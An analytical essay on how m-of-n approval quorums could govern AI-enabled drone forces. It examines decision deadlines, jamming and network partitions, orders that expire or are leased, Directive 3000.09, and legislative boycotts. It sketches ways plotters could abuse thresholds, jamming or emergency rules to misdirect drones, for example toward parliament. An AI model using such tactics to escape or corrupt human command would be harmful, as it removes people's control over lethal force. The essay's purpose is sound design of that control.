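For a nuclear decision, a minute per person is probably too short. If each official needs an average of five minutes to think, the third approval arrives on average after just under four minutes and the fourth after about six and a half, which is longer than Blair's six-minute limit.

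### Firing too soon

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for an incoming missile and killed both airmen. The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004), a report on the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The aircraft's identification system had failed, and The Register (2004) reports that the Patriot crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

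The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The delay caused by a quorum might therefore have saved the airmen. But if the object had been a missile, the same delay could have let it kill the people the battery was protecting. More approvers would have added little judgment if they all saw the same wrong symbol.

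The Army then put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate step. On 2 April a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status, which was meant only as preparation. The change triggered an automatic engagement that killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. A quorum could make the same mistake if its members approved a command to get ready and the software treated that approval as permission to fire.

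SpaceNews reports that between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar. Patriots appear to have intercepted nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News. The two friendly aircraft were 18 percent of the eleven targets, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

CBS News describes the Patriot as almost completely automatic, with the operator having seconds to override it or let it fire. In that mode, it fires unless the operator intervenes. Adding a quorum would help only if the designers also changed this default, because otherwise the missile would still launch if five officials failed to answer.

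False warnings of nuclear attack have so far ended better. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display a Soviet attack. Chambers and colleagues say that officials identified every past false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes similar Soviet errors. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander ran training data for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

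The best-known case is from September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger. Soviet leaders on a conference call could first issue a preliminary command, which only opened the channels for a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order. Even if Petrov's superiors had believed the alarm, at that stage they would at most have issued the preliminary command.

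This pattern is useful for a quorum because the approvers can meet early, on weak evidence, to authorize reversible preparations, and leave the irreversible step until the evidence is better. The Soviet Union could wait for the first explosions because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack, but a city's air defences have to act before then.

A quorum also needs a filter to screen out false alarms before they reach its members. The Center for Defense Information counted 20,784 false indications of attack from American warning systems from 1977 through 1984, or about seven a day, and more than 5 percent needed a second look. Officials who received a call about each one would soon stop answering. But filtering out nearly all the errors is also risky. Podvig (2006) argues that operators are less likely to question a false alarm from a system they consider reliable, so a better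 warning system could make a mistaken launch more likely.

### Firing too late

Chambers and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, in which a president runs out of time before ordering a strike that would have helped. Clear examples of slow approval are harder to find, partly because investigators may blame poor detection, bad training and slow approval together.

The hijackings of 11 September 2001 may be the clearest case. According to the 9/11 Commission, the vice-president authorized fighters to shoot down an airliner approaching Washington between 10:10 and 10:15. United Airlines Flight 93 had already crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought back. The authorization reached the regional air-defence centre at 10:31, and officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The Commission estimated that, had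 it not crashed, the plane would probably have reached Washington before 10:23, so the authorization would have arrived too late even though only one person had to approve it.

Faster approval doesn't help someone who hasn't recognised the threat. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's officers already had authority to fire in self-defence but didn't use it.

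### Timing human approval of AI

No public experiment or exercise from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed a group of officials approving a counter-drone engagement or an AI-recommended strike. The available figures are for single operators, and most come from proposals or disputed reports.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to consider an autonomous lethal engagement. The group argues that people can't form even a basic picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Recognising an obstacle on a road is much easier than judging whether a strike is lawful, so five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious error but is far too short for a quorum to decide. The proposal excludes defensive systems that must act without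 delay.

*The Cove*, the Australian Army's professional forum, published an article in 2026 about a commander who has 90 seconds to approve an AI-recommended strike, including 30 seconds for a legal officer. The scenario is hypothetical, so its timings are not measurements. The article suggests that units require a second approver for riskier strikes and limit how long that person can take to answer, but it does not suggest a specific limit.

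The most widely cited figure comes from the war in Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has rejected these figures as baseless. If the figure is right, five approvers working the same way would have spent a combined 100 seconds on each target without anyone properly examining it.

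A useful exercise would send real approvers a mix of sound and flawed orders at unexpected times. It would record both how long they took and how many flaws they caught, because measuring time alone would favour people who approve everything.

### Approving the rules in advance

The usual answer to short deadlines is for the quorum to approve rules of engagement in advance. The approvers decide what the weapons may attack, where and for how long, and an operator or a machine then decides on each shot. This gives the quorum hours to decide, even if the decision to fire must be made within seconds.

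Advance approval can also prevent an error that faster decisions would not. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies over Iraq. He told the Los Angeles Times that if the system couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. A quorum could have debated whether Patriots should fire at aircraft before the invasion began.

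The objection is that broad approval leaves the quorum with nothing to decide. Suppose three of the five officials authorize the drones to "defend the country against hostile forces" for a year. One commander can then decide who is hostile throughout that year without returning to the quorum, so the effective threshold for an attack falls from three approvals to one.

Its defenders can reply that the quorum can limit the scope, duration and force of what it approves. For example, it might let the drones shoot down uncrewed aircraft over the sea within 40 kilometres of the southern ports, from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., using no more than 60 interceptors. A corrupt operator could waste those interceptors or destroy a friendly drone, but could not use the drones to surround parliament. Before voting, the approvers should identify the worst act the order would allow and ask whether they would trust one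 person with it.

Caps on position, time and number of shots are easier to enforce than caps on the type of target. Software can check all three, although an enemy may try to falsify the drones' position or the time. A cap on the type of target depends on the machine's ability to identify it. A "missiles only" rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system had classified it as a missile.

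Tight caps can leave the defenders helpless in a large attack. If the enemy sends enough drones to use up all 60 interceptors in ten minutes, the quorum could start voting on the next 60 when half are gone, which leaves five minutes. If three or more officials can be reached and average a minute each, the 3-of-5 rule will almost always finish in time. Early voting also works for orders with a time limit. If the vote on tomorrow's order starts six hours before today's expires, the officials can try several times to reach a missing colleague.

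Advance approval also makes the quorum responsible for mistakes that follow from its rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed their rules of engagement. A quorum that had approved those rules would have needed a way to learn of the error and change the rules before another crew followed them.

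### Which decisions are really urgent

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced time pressure. It is inherent when the threat sets the deadline, as with missiles already in flight, and induced when an organisation creates it. According to press reports on Gaza, AI increased the supply of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Many of these targets would presumably still have been there an hour later.

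AI doesn't necessarily give officials more time when decision time is inherently short. If a system detects a launch a minute sooner but officials need two minutes to check the warning, they have lost a minute. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that people trust machines too readily under this kind of pressure. He also notes that only some nuclear decisions, such as launch on warning, must be made within minutes, while leaders may have days or weeks for others.

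Even the nuclear deadline is partly a choice. The president has only minutes to decide because missiles in fixed silos might not survive an attack. Submarines can wait months for orders, so Blair would eliminate the silo missiles and end launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of a quick launch because they think it deters an attack, but they too want forces and communications that can survive one, so that a president feels less pressure to launch early. A government could similarly give its quorum more time by protecting the drones and their bases.

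A simple test of urgency is what the government would lose by waiting ten minutes, and whether it could recover the loss. An invasion fleet 150 kilometres offshore, moving at 30 kilometres an hour, is five hours away. The officials can take half an hour to decide whether to send the drones south, as long as the drones' flight time leaves enough margin. A missile heading for the drones' base may be seconds away, so the machines need advance authority to defend the base. An order to surround parliament has no such deadline, and officials who receive one marked "urgent" should ask who set the deadline.

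## Jamming and broken communications

The reply times above assume a working network. If an enemy jams the radios or cuts the cables, the government may be unable to form a quorum even if every approver is alive and willing to answer. Engineers call this a network partition, in which a system's members are split into groups and messages pass within each group but not between them.

Suppose a government has seven approvers, all honest. Four are in the capital and three are at a southern base when the links between the two places fail. The table shows who can still issue an order after this split and after two others.

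| Threshold (m of 7) | Split of 4 and 3 | Split of 5 and 2 | Split of 3, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both groups | Only the five | Only the three |
| 4 | Only the four | Only the five | Nobody |
| 5 | Nobody | Only the five | Nobody |

With a threshold of three, the capital can validly order the drones to attack while the base validly orders them to hold, even if nobody lies or signs twice. With a threshold of five, neither side can issue an order, even though all seven approvers are available. Four is the only threshold that lets exactly one side act however the seven divide into two groups. No threshold guarantees this for an even number of approvers, because they can split equally, as six people can into three and three.

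The 4-of-7 rule is still vulnerable because two quorums can overlap in only one member. If one of the four people in the capital secretly has a satellite phone that reaches the base, that person can sign "attack" with the other three in the capital and "hold" with the three at the base, giving each order four signatures. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three people would have to sign both orders.

### The CAP theorem

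Any system spread over several computers faces a choice of this kind, according to the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency means that every answer reflects the latest completed change, and availability means that every working computer eventually answers every request it receives. The theorem states that no system can guarantee both if the network may lose messages between its parts.

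The proof needs only two command posts, north and south. Each keeps a record of the drones' current order, which is "hold". Jamming then blocks every message between the posts. An authorized officer tells the north post to change the order to "attack". If the system is available, the north post must accept the change without hearing from the south. A drone then asks the south post for its orders. The south post has received nothing, so it must answer as it would if nobody had changed the order. It therefore answers "hold", which is out of date. To prevent this, either the north post must refuse the change or the south post must refuse to answer, and either refusal makes the system unavailable.

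The CAP theorem allows a partition to last forever, so a system can't get around it by waiting for the jamming to stop. In practice partitions do end, and a government that insists on consistency has to accept a delay. How much the delay matters depends on the order. Brewer pointed out in a 2012 article, *CAP Twelve Years Later*, that designers can choose between consistency and availability separately for different operations. A government could insist on consistency for a strike on a foreign port and accept some inconsistency for a change of patrol route, which it can reverse when the link returns.

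Another option is to divide the force by region and let officials command only the drones in their own region. Both halves of a partitioned country could then act without contradicting each other. But the south could not call on the northern drones during an invasion, and plotters would need to capture only one regional quorum to control a force.

### From the approvers to the machines

An order approved by a full quorum has no effect if it never reaches the drones. Changing the threshold does not make delivery more reliable, because a jammer can block an order with seven signatures as easily as an order with one.

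Jamming can do more harm by blocking a cancellation than by blocking the original order. Suppose an order to attack a supposed invasion fleet reaches 900 of 1,000 drones. The approvers then learn that the fleet is a convoy of ferries, but by now the jamming has spread and their cancellation reaches only 600 drones, so at least 300 will attack anyway.

The approvers can't be sure which drones received the cancellation. If a drone doesn't confirm it, the jammer may have blocked either the cancellation or the confirmation. Sending confirmations of confirmations doesn't help. The sender of the last message in an exchange never knows whether it arrived, so a plan that is certain to work has to work without that message. The same is then true of the message before it, and so on until no messages are left. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

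### Orders that end by themselves

A government needs no confirmation if its orders expire. Suppose the approvers sign an order for drones to attack ships off the southern coast until 6 a.m. If the link fails at midnight, the drones still stop at six without further instructions. An expiry time also prevents an enemy from rebroadcasting a recorded order a month later. The drawback is that legitimate orders expire too. If the jamming lasts until noon, the drones can't defend the coast after six, even if all the approvers want them to continue.

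A lease is a short-term permission that each new contact extends. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a server. If one of those computers stops responding, the server can wait for its lease to end and then change the file without a reply.

Each contact with headquarters might renew a drone's current order for an hour. If contact normally comes every ten minutes, a drone has between 50 and 60 minutes left when jamming starts. It can carry on through any blackout shorter than 50 minutes, and it will follow a cancelled order for at most an hour after its last contact. A twelve-hour lease would outlast most jamming but could leave a rogue force active for half a day. The length of the lease trades safety against liveness much as the threshold does, except that an enemy who wants to stop the drones needs a jammer instead of a blocking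 group.

Officials can't sign a renewal every ten minutes, so a server at headquarters would have to send the renewals. The drones should let it renew only orders that the quorum has signed, and only up to the expiry time in the order. Someone who seized the server could then stop the drones or keep a signed order going until it expired, but could not give them a new one. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli recommends enforcing authority outside the AI model, preferably with hardware outside its control. A clock in such hardware could enforce both the ten-minute limit and the order's expiry time. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so the drones wouldn't need satellite time, which an enemy can fake.

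Limits on where an order is valid also keep working when drones lose contact. But if the approvers have limited the drones to the open sea and the fleet lands soldiers, the drones can't follow them ashore.

An area limit also works only if the drone can determine its position. Satellite positioning signals are weak and easy to jam, and the defenders themselves may jam them. Israel's military acknowledged in April 2024 that it was disrupting GPS over its own country to throw incoming weapons off course. A drone that cannot determine its position must stop or risk leaving its area, unless it can navigate another way, such as by comparing the ground below with stored images.

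### Jamming in Ukraine

According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of them need a continuous link to an operator, and they crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance breaks that link. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. That range includes failures from every cause, so the share lost to jamming alone must be smaller.

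These figures probably overstate the danger to a quorum's orders. A pilot needs live video for the whole flight, while a signed order fits in a few kilobytes, and headquarters can repeat it until a copy gets through.

The links between headquarters have also failed, sometimes all at once. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. On 24 July 2025, Starlink, the satellite service that many Ukrainian units depend on, went down for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the outage affected the entire front. Starlink attributed the outage to a failure in its own software. Seven approvers who all rely on one satellite company could therefore lose contact with one another without any enemy action.

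The Russian and Ukrainian armies are both moving work from the operator to the drone. CSIS reports that software for recognising targets or helping with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. Its paper is inconsistent about full autonomy, stating first that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

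Onboard autonomy lets a drone keep following an order through jamming, whether the order is rightful or wrongful. A drone that crashes when its link fails at least stops following a plotter's order.

Armies can also let lower-ranking commanders make more decisions. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes Svod, battlefield software that Russia is reportedly introducing. Svod combines data from drones and other sensors, is meant to speed up decisions at lower levels, and is less centralized than the systems Western countries have tried to build. But the article attributes the change to battlefield pressure and to officers who could not decide in time, so it is weak evidence that jamming causes armies to disperse command. The article also warns that such networks can create new openings for spoofing and intrusion.

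### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a US Department of Defense directive, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets on their own if communications failed or degraded. Such weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive no longer contains this rule.

The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that rule but has a more general one. A weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A jammed weapon that can't meet those limits would have to break off, because it can't get further input. But a drone that loses its link halfway to the target may still finish the attack if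 it stays within the limits, which makes the rule closer to an expiring order than to a lease.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in the commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the time limit dates from 2012 and the area limit is new. Scharre also notes that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs senior review, apart from some defensive and non-lethal uses. A drone that lets an operator choose targets while the link works, but selects them itself when jammed, would normally need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

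Another change makes some weapons more dependent on their communications links. The 2012 text let supervised autonomous weapons defend a base without special approval only if they were located with people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 text lets such weapons operate away from their operators, over a network. If the network fails, the operator may have no way to switch them off.

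The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than eliminate them. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that armies now adopt AI tools so quickly that they have little time to test them under jamming or spoofing.

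In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September, with yearly reviews after that, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update still seems to be pending, so the 2023 version probably remains in force. That version requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with care and within the law, but has no rule for approvers who can't reach one another.

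### Hold, continue or shut down

A drone that can't receive a valid order takes its default action. The best default depends on what the drone was doing when it lost contact. In the table, holding means staying in place without attacking, and shutting down means landing.

| Situation when contact fails | Hold | Continue | Shut down | Default the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, drones defending the right coast | Drones circle while the fleet lands | Drones keep attacking the fleet | The coast is undefended | Shut down or hold |
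| Invasion, drones patrolling the wrong coast | The fleet lands unopposed | The fleet lands unopposed | Both coasts are undefended | Any, but preferably shut down |
| Coup, drones surrounding parliament | Drones stay but don't fire | The siege goes on | The siege ends | Continue |
| Coup, loyal drones guarding parliament | Drones stay but don't fire | The guard stays in place | The guard disappears | Shut down |

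An invader gains most if a force shuts down when its communications are jammed. Plotters who have already got their order through want the force to keep following it, because they can then jam the recall. If loyal drones stand in their way, the plotters want those drones to shut down. Holding position is less of a compromise than it appears, because people inside parliament can't know that the drones overhead won't fire.

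The choice between continuing and shutting down therefore depends on how likely the last order is to be rightful. Suppose the drones are following a wrongful order in 1 blackout out of 20. Continuing is then the better default unless continuing a wrongful order does more than 19 times as much harm as stopping a rightful one. The 1 in 20 figure is only an illustration, and plotters would raise it by jamming the network just after sending their own order.

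One default for the whole force is probably a mistake. The approvers could write a default into each order, so that drones defending the coast continue until the order expires, while drones over the capital return to base after 15 minutes without contact. The 15-minute limit would quickly end a drone siege of parliament if contact were lost, but it would also let plotters with a jammer remove loyal drones guarding the building, so people should guard it as well.

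Handing the decision to a person isn't a reliable default either. Oktenli wants a machine to do so whenever it has less reason to trust its inputs, but a jammer can corrupt those inputs and cut the machine off from the person at the same time.

Civil aviation also has to plan for aircraft that lose their command link. RTCA's *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) gives guidance on standard procedures for uncrewed aircraft flying under instrument flight rules. Standard procedures help air traffic controllers predict where an aircraft will go after it loses its link. An enemy with a jammer could use the same information, so a government has reason to keep its drones' exact waiting times and return routes secret.

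## Boycotts by members of a quorum

Approvers can also make themselves unreachable on purpose. In a strategic absence, several members of a body stay away together so that it can't act. Legislators have long used this tactic, and whether it works depends on what counts toward the quorum.

An approval rule, such as the m-of-n quorum, counts consents out of all the members, so staying away has the same effect as refusing. A presence rule requires a minimum number of members to attend and then decides by the votes of those present.

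| Rule | The four vote no | The four stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Six approvals out of nine | Blocked, with 5 approvals | Blocked, with 5 approvals |
| Six present, then a simple majority | Passes, 5 to 4 | Blocked, with 5 present |
| Five present, then two-thirds of those present | Blocked, with 5 of 9 | Passes, with 5 of 5 |

Opponents who would lose a vote can still block it by staying away if the supporters have too few members to make a quorum on their own. The Texas House of Representatives was in this position in August 2025. It has 150 seats, needs 100 members present, and passes bills by a simple majority. Republicans, who wanted a new map of congressional districts, held 88 seats, according to CBS News' *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*. The Democrats could not outvote them, but 51 absences would deny the House a quorum. The Texas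 Tribune (2025) reported that more than 50 Democrats left the state and attendance stayed around 95.

South Korea's National Assembly voted under two different rules on 7 December 2024, four days after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly imposed martial law. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats. Overriding Yoon's veto of a bill to investigate his wife required two-thirds of the members present, so the opposition could have passed the bill alone if the ruling party had stayed away. The ruling party attended, and the bill failed with 198 votes, two short. Impeaching Yoon required two-thirds of all members, or 200. Nearly all of the ruling party walked out of that vote. Only 195 members voted, and the speaker declared the vote invalid.

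Voting no would also have blocked the impeachment if everyone in the party had done so. But the ballot was secret, eight defectors would have been enough to impeach, and at least six of the party's members had just voted for the investigation. The walkout let party leaders see who went back into the chamber. A week later the party's members took part, and the assembly impeached Yoon with 204 votes.

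A member that boycotts a vote can also lose its veto. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the UN Security Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. Substantive decisions required seven of the Council's eleven votes, including the "concurring votes" of its five permanent members. When North Korea invaded the South in June, the Council recommended military help for South Korea by seven votes to one in the Soviet delegate's absence. The Soviet government argued that the resolution was void because an absent permanent member cannot concur, but the other members went ahead. When the Soviet delegate returned in August, he could veto new resolutions but could not undo those already passed.

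Members of a command quorum who try to block an order by staying away could lose their power to block it. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four officials can stop an order by answering "no". But if the rule also passes authority to deputies after an hour of silence, four officials who ignore the call may let their deputies decide instead.

### The veto and its price

Under an approval rule, any blocking group (n − m + 1 members) can veto an order, whatever its members' reasons. The table shows this for nine approvers, along with the chance that a rightful order fails if each approver who isn't boycotting has an independent 10 percent chance of being unreachable.

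| Threshold (m of 9) | Members who can block | Order fails, no boycott | Order fails, two members boycotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 7 | 3 | 5.3% | 52% |

Two boycotters cannot block a command by themselves under any of these rules. But under the 7-of-9 rule, they can block one if any of the other seven members is out of reach, which happens about half the time.

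Members with a veto can also use it to demand unrelated concessions. Three of the nine officials might agree that the drones should go south and still refuse to sign until the government restores a ministry's budget or drops a prosecution. They can demand more when a delay would do more harm, so they have the most leverage in an emergency.

Republicans in Oregon's Senate made this kind of trade in 2019. The Senate has 30 members and needs 20 present, so 11 absences stop it. In May the Republicans walked out over a business tax meant to raise $1 billion a year for schools. According to *Triumphs And Bruising Battles Made Oregon's 2019 Legislative Session* (VanderHart and Dake, 2019), they returned after four days under a deal that killed bills on vaccination and gun control and called for a "reset" of a climate bill. The tax passed. But the two sides had never agreed on what "reset" meant,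 and in June the Republicans walked out again over the climate bill.

The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the Sejm, worked by unanimity. Under the *liberum veto*, a minority of one deputy could end a session and void everything agreed during it. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session and left, so his colleagues couldn't persuade him to withdraw the objection. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

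Historians now tend to treat the veto as partly a symptom of the Commonwealth's decline, though older histories often blamed it for the country's collapse and its partition among Russia, Prussia and Austria. Great landowners and foreign courts that wanted a weak Sejm paid deputies to break it up, and local assemblies took over some of its work. Nobles could also form a confederation, a league whose Sejm decided by majority, and a confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791. A foreign government could similarly block a 9-of-9 command quorum by bribing any one of its nine members.

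### Who can wait longer

Both Texas walkouts failed. In July 2021, more than 50 Democrats flew to Washington to stop an elections bill. The Texas Tribune's *Texas House finally makes quorum, but Democrats say Republicans cheated* (2021) reports that after 38 days the House registered 99 members present, exactly the number needed for a quorum, although colleagues had marked some absent members as present. Nobody asked for a strict count, and the bill became law.

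In 2025 the Texas House Democrats stayed away for two weeks. The governor, Greg Abbott, called a new session with nearly the same agenda, and the map passed 88 to 52 two days after they returned, according to Fox 4's *Texas House Democrats fined over $9,000 each for 2025 quorum break*. The Republicans offered no concessions, but the Democrats called the walkout a success because it had drawn national attention and California had unveiled a map to offset the Texas one.

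Boycotts in Oregon were more successful. In 2020 Republicans walked out over another climate bill, and the 35-day session ended three days early without passing it. Bills on earthquakes, wildfires and housing also failed, as Dake (2020) reported in *Oregon's 2020 Legislative Session Ends With Little To Show After Republican Walkout*. In 2023 a six-week walkout stalled hundreds of bills, according to the Associated Press (2024). It ended ten days before the session had to close, and Jaquiss (2023) reports that the Senate then reduced a broad gun bill to a ban on untraceable "ghost guns".

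Timing probably explains much of the difference. In Texas the majority could outwait the absentees by starting a new session, but in Oregon the session was about to end and Democrats stood to lose the rest of their agenda. The evidence is thin, since there are only a few cases and the 2019 climate bill apparently lacked enough Democratic votes to pass anyway.

Military orders also have deadlines, often far shorter than legislative ones. Texas Republicans lost 38 days in 2021 while boycotting legislators stayed in Washington, but they still passed their law. A government facing an invasion fleet five hours offshore can't wait for absent officials to return.

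### Obstruction or protection

Abbott argued that if a small group of absentees could stay away until one session ended, it could do so in every session, and might bankrupt the state to get its way. Gene Wu, the Democrats' leader, replied that he was representing his constituents by refusing to let the House pass laws they opposed. Texas's founders deliberately set a high quorum, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), while most states require only a majority. The higher quorum would give no protection if 88 members could do everything that 100 can.

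In *In re Greg Abbott* (2021), Justice James Blacklock of the Texas Supreme Court noted that the sentence in the state's constitution that sets the two-thirds quorum also lets the members present compel the others to attend. The clause therefore lets a minority break a quorum but doesn't give it an absolute veto, because the majority may force one. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a command quorum, because a rule that counts approvals is meant to let a large enough minority block a command.

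People's views of walkouts tend to follow their party. Oregon Democrats said Republican walkouts undermined democracy, then cheered the Democratic walkout in Texas, according to OPB's *Oregon Democrats cheer on Texas walkout while Republicans see ‘hypocrisy’* (2025). It would help to judge walkouts by tests that don't depend on which side the absentees are on.

One possible test is whether the stated reason concerns the blocked act, and whether changing that act would end the boycott. The Texans objected to the map they were blocking. By contrast, the Soviet complaint about China's seat was unrelated to Korea, as Oregon's vaccine bills were to a school tax. Some cases are mixed. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's House Republicans cited both a gas-tax vote and the handling of a workplace complaint when they boycotted a session in February 2026. Reasons are also easy to invent. For example,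 an official holding out for a bribe will presumably claim to have legal doubts.

The length of a boycott is harder to fake. Earlier that month, all 12 of Oregon's Republican senators missed one floor session over the gas-tax bill, and their leader called it a "pause button", according to *Republicans are a no-show in Oregon Senate as contentious bill vote nears* (VanderHart, 2026). They returned the next day, and Democrats rescheduled the vote. A pause that gives people time to answer an objection looks more like protection than an open-ended absence does. But even a short absence can kill a proposal close to its deadline. The gas-tax bill had to become law by 25 February to have any effect, so another week's absence would have killed it.

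The third consideration is urgency. Blocking an electoral map more than a year before the elections does less immediate harm than blocking an air defence order during an attack. Majorities and plotters can both manufacture urgency, though. Software can't apply any of these tests reliably, but a court or an inquiry could apply them afterwards if the rule required every approver to record an answer and a reason.

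### Remedies and their abuse

Compelling attendance works when a quorum only requires members to be present. The Texas House may have absent members arrested, as Blacklock's 2021 opinion confirmed, and the Democrats left the state to avoid this. But an arrest can't produce a valid approval, since an official who signs under guard has been coerced. A government should compel members of a command quorum to do no more than answer yes or no. Plotters could abuse even that power by detaining opponents on the pretext of securing their attendance.

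Texas has also fined absent legislators. Most of those absent in 2025 owed $8,354, more than their annual salary of $7,200, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that new House rules take away two years of seniority for each day of absence after the first three, and that a new law limits the political donations absentees can accept to the amount of a legislator's daily allowance, which was $221 at the time.

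In 2022 Oregon's voters approved a harsher penalty, Measure 113, which bars legislators from the following term if they have ten or more unexcused absences in a session (*Knopp v. Griffin-Valade*, Oregon Supreme Court). The six-week walkout began about six months after the vote, and ten senators lost the right to run again. Once they had passed the limit, the measure gave them no further reason to return. In February 2026 the absent senators had attended an earlier session the same day, so none received an unexcused absence. The measure may therefore limit the length of boycotts more than their number, although one short boycott is little evidence.

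Penalties give power to whoever decides which absences count. The Texas committee excused a member who was undergoing fertility treatment and reduced the fine of one who was visiting a sick relative, but it approved the other fines 6 to 5 along party lines. Courthouse News reports that a lawyer in a lawsuit over Measure 113 argued that the Senate president had changed excused absences to unexcused ones after the fact. The courts still refused to treat the walkout as protected speech, and OPB (2024) reports that federal appeals judges considered it a use of the senators' official power. A command quorum could likewise penalise officials for not responding, but if it also penalised them for refusing, they would soon approve everything.

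Counting silence as consent would keep any boycott from blocking an order, but it would also defeat the purpose of the quorum. Under a 6-of-9 rule, one corrupt approver could jam five colleagues' communications and have six approvals, counting their own. The ordinary m-of-n rule counts silence as refusal, so the jammer could only block orders.

A threshold that falls after repeated absences has a similar weakness. Suppose a 6-of-9 quorum drops anyone who misses three votes in a row and then requires two-thirds of the remaining members. Once three members are dropped, the rule becomes 4-of-6. A faction of four could keep three opponents off the network, call three votes in one night, and have enough votes to command the drones by morning.

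The Texas House calculates its quorum from the seats that are filled, so two vacancies in 2021 cut the number from 100 to 99. In 2025, Governor Abbott and the attorney general asked the state's supreme court to remove certain absentees from office. Removing eight would have reduced the House to 142 members and its quorum to 95, the number of members then attending.

The court refused in May 2026. In *In Re State of Texas*, Blacklock (2026) reasoned that political pressure and the House's own measures had restored the quorum without judicial intervention. In *In re Greg Abbott*, a concurring opinion in the same case, Sullivan urged the court to be ready to consider removals next time.

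Lowering the threshold openly is also difficult when the minority that can break the quorum can block the change. In 2025, Texas legislator Gerdes proposed a constitutional amendment, *H.J.R. No. 7*, to reduce the quorum to a majority. The amendment needs 100 House votes to go to voters, and Republicans are 12 short, according to Ballotpedia.

Alternates leave both n and m unchanged. If the government chooses them, it can replace an opponent by making that person miss a deadline. If the members choose their own, the alternates may join the boycott. The institution that appointed each member could instead name that member's alternate in peacetime. As with deputies, an alternate should step in only when a member fails to respond, not when the member refuses to authorize a command.

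## Emergency rules that lower the threshold

Boycotts, jamming and strikes do the most harm in an emergency, so a government might require fewer approvals once someone declares one. For example, redirecting the drones might take five approvals out of seven in normal times and two during an invasion. Two surviving approvers could then send the drones to defend the coast, but two plotters could also send them to parliament if they got someone to declare an invasion.

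### Break-glass access

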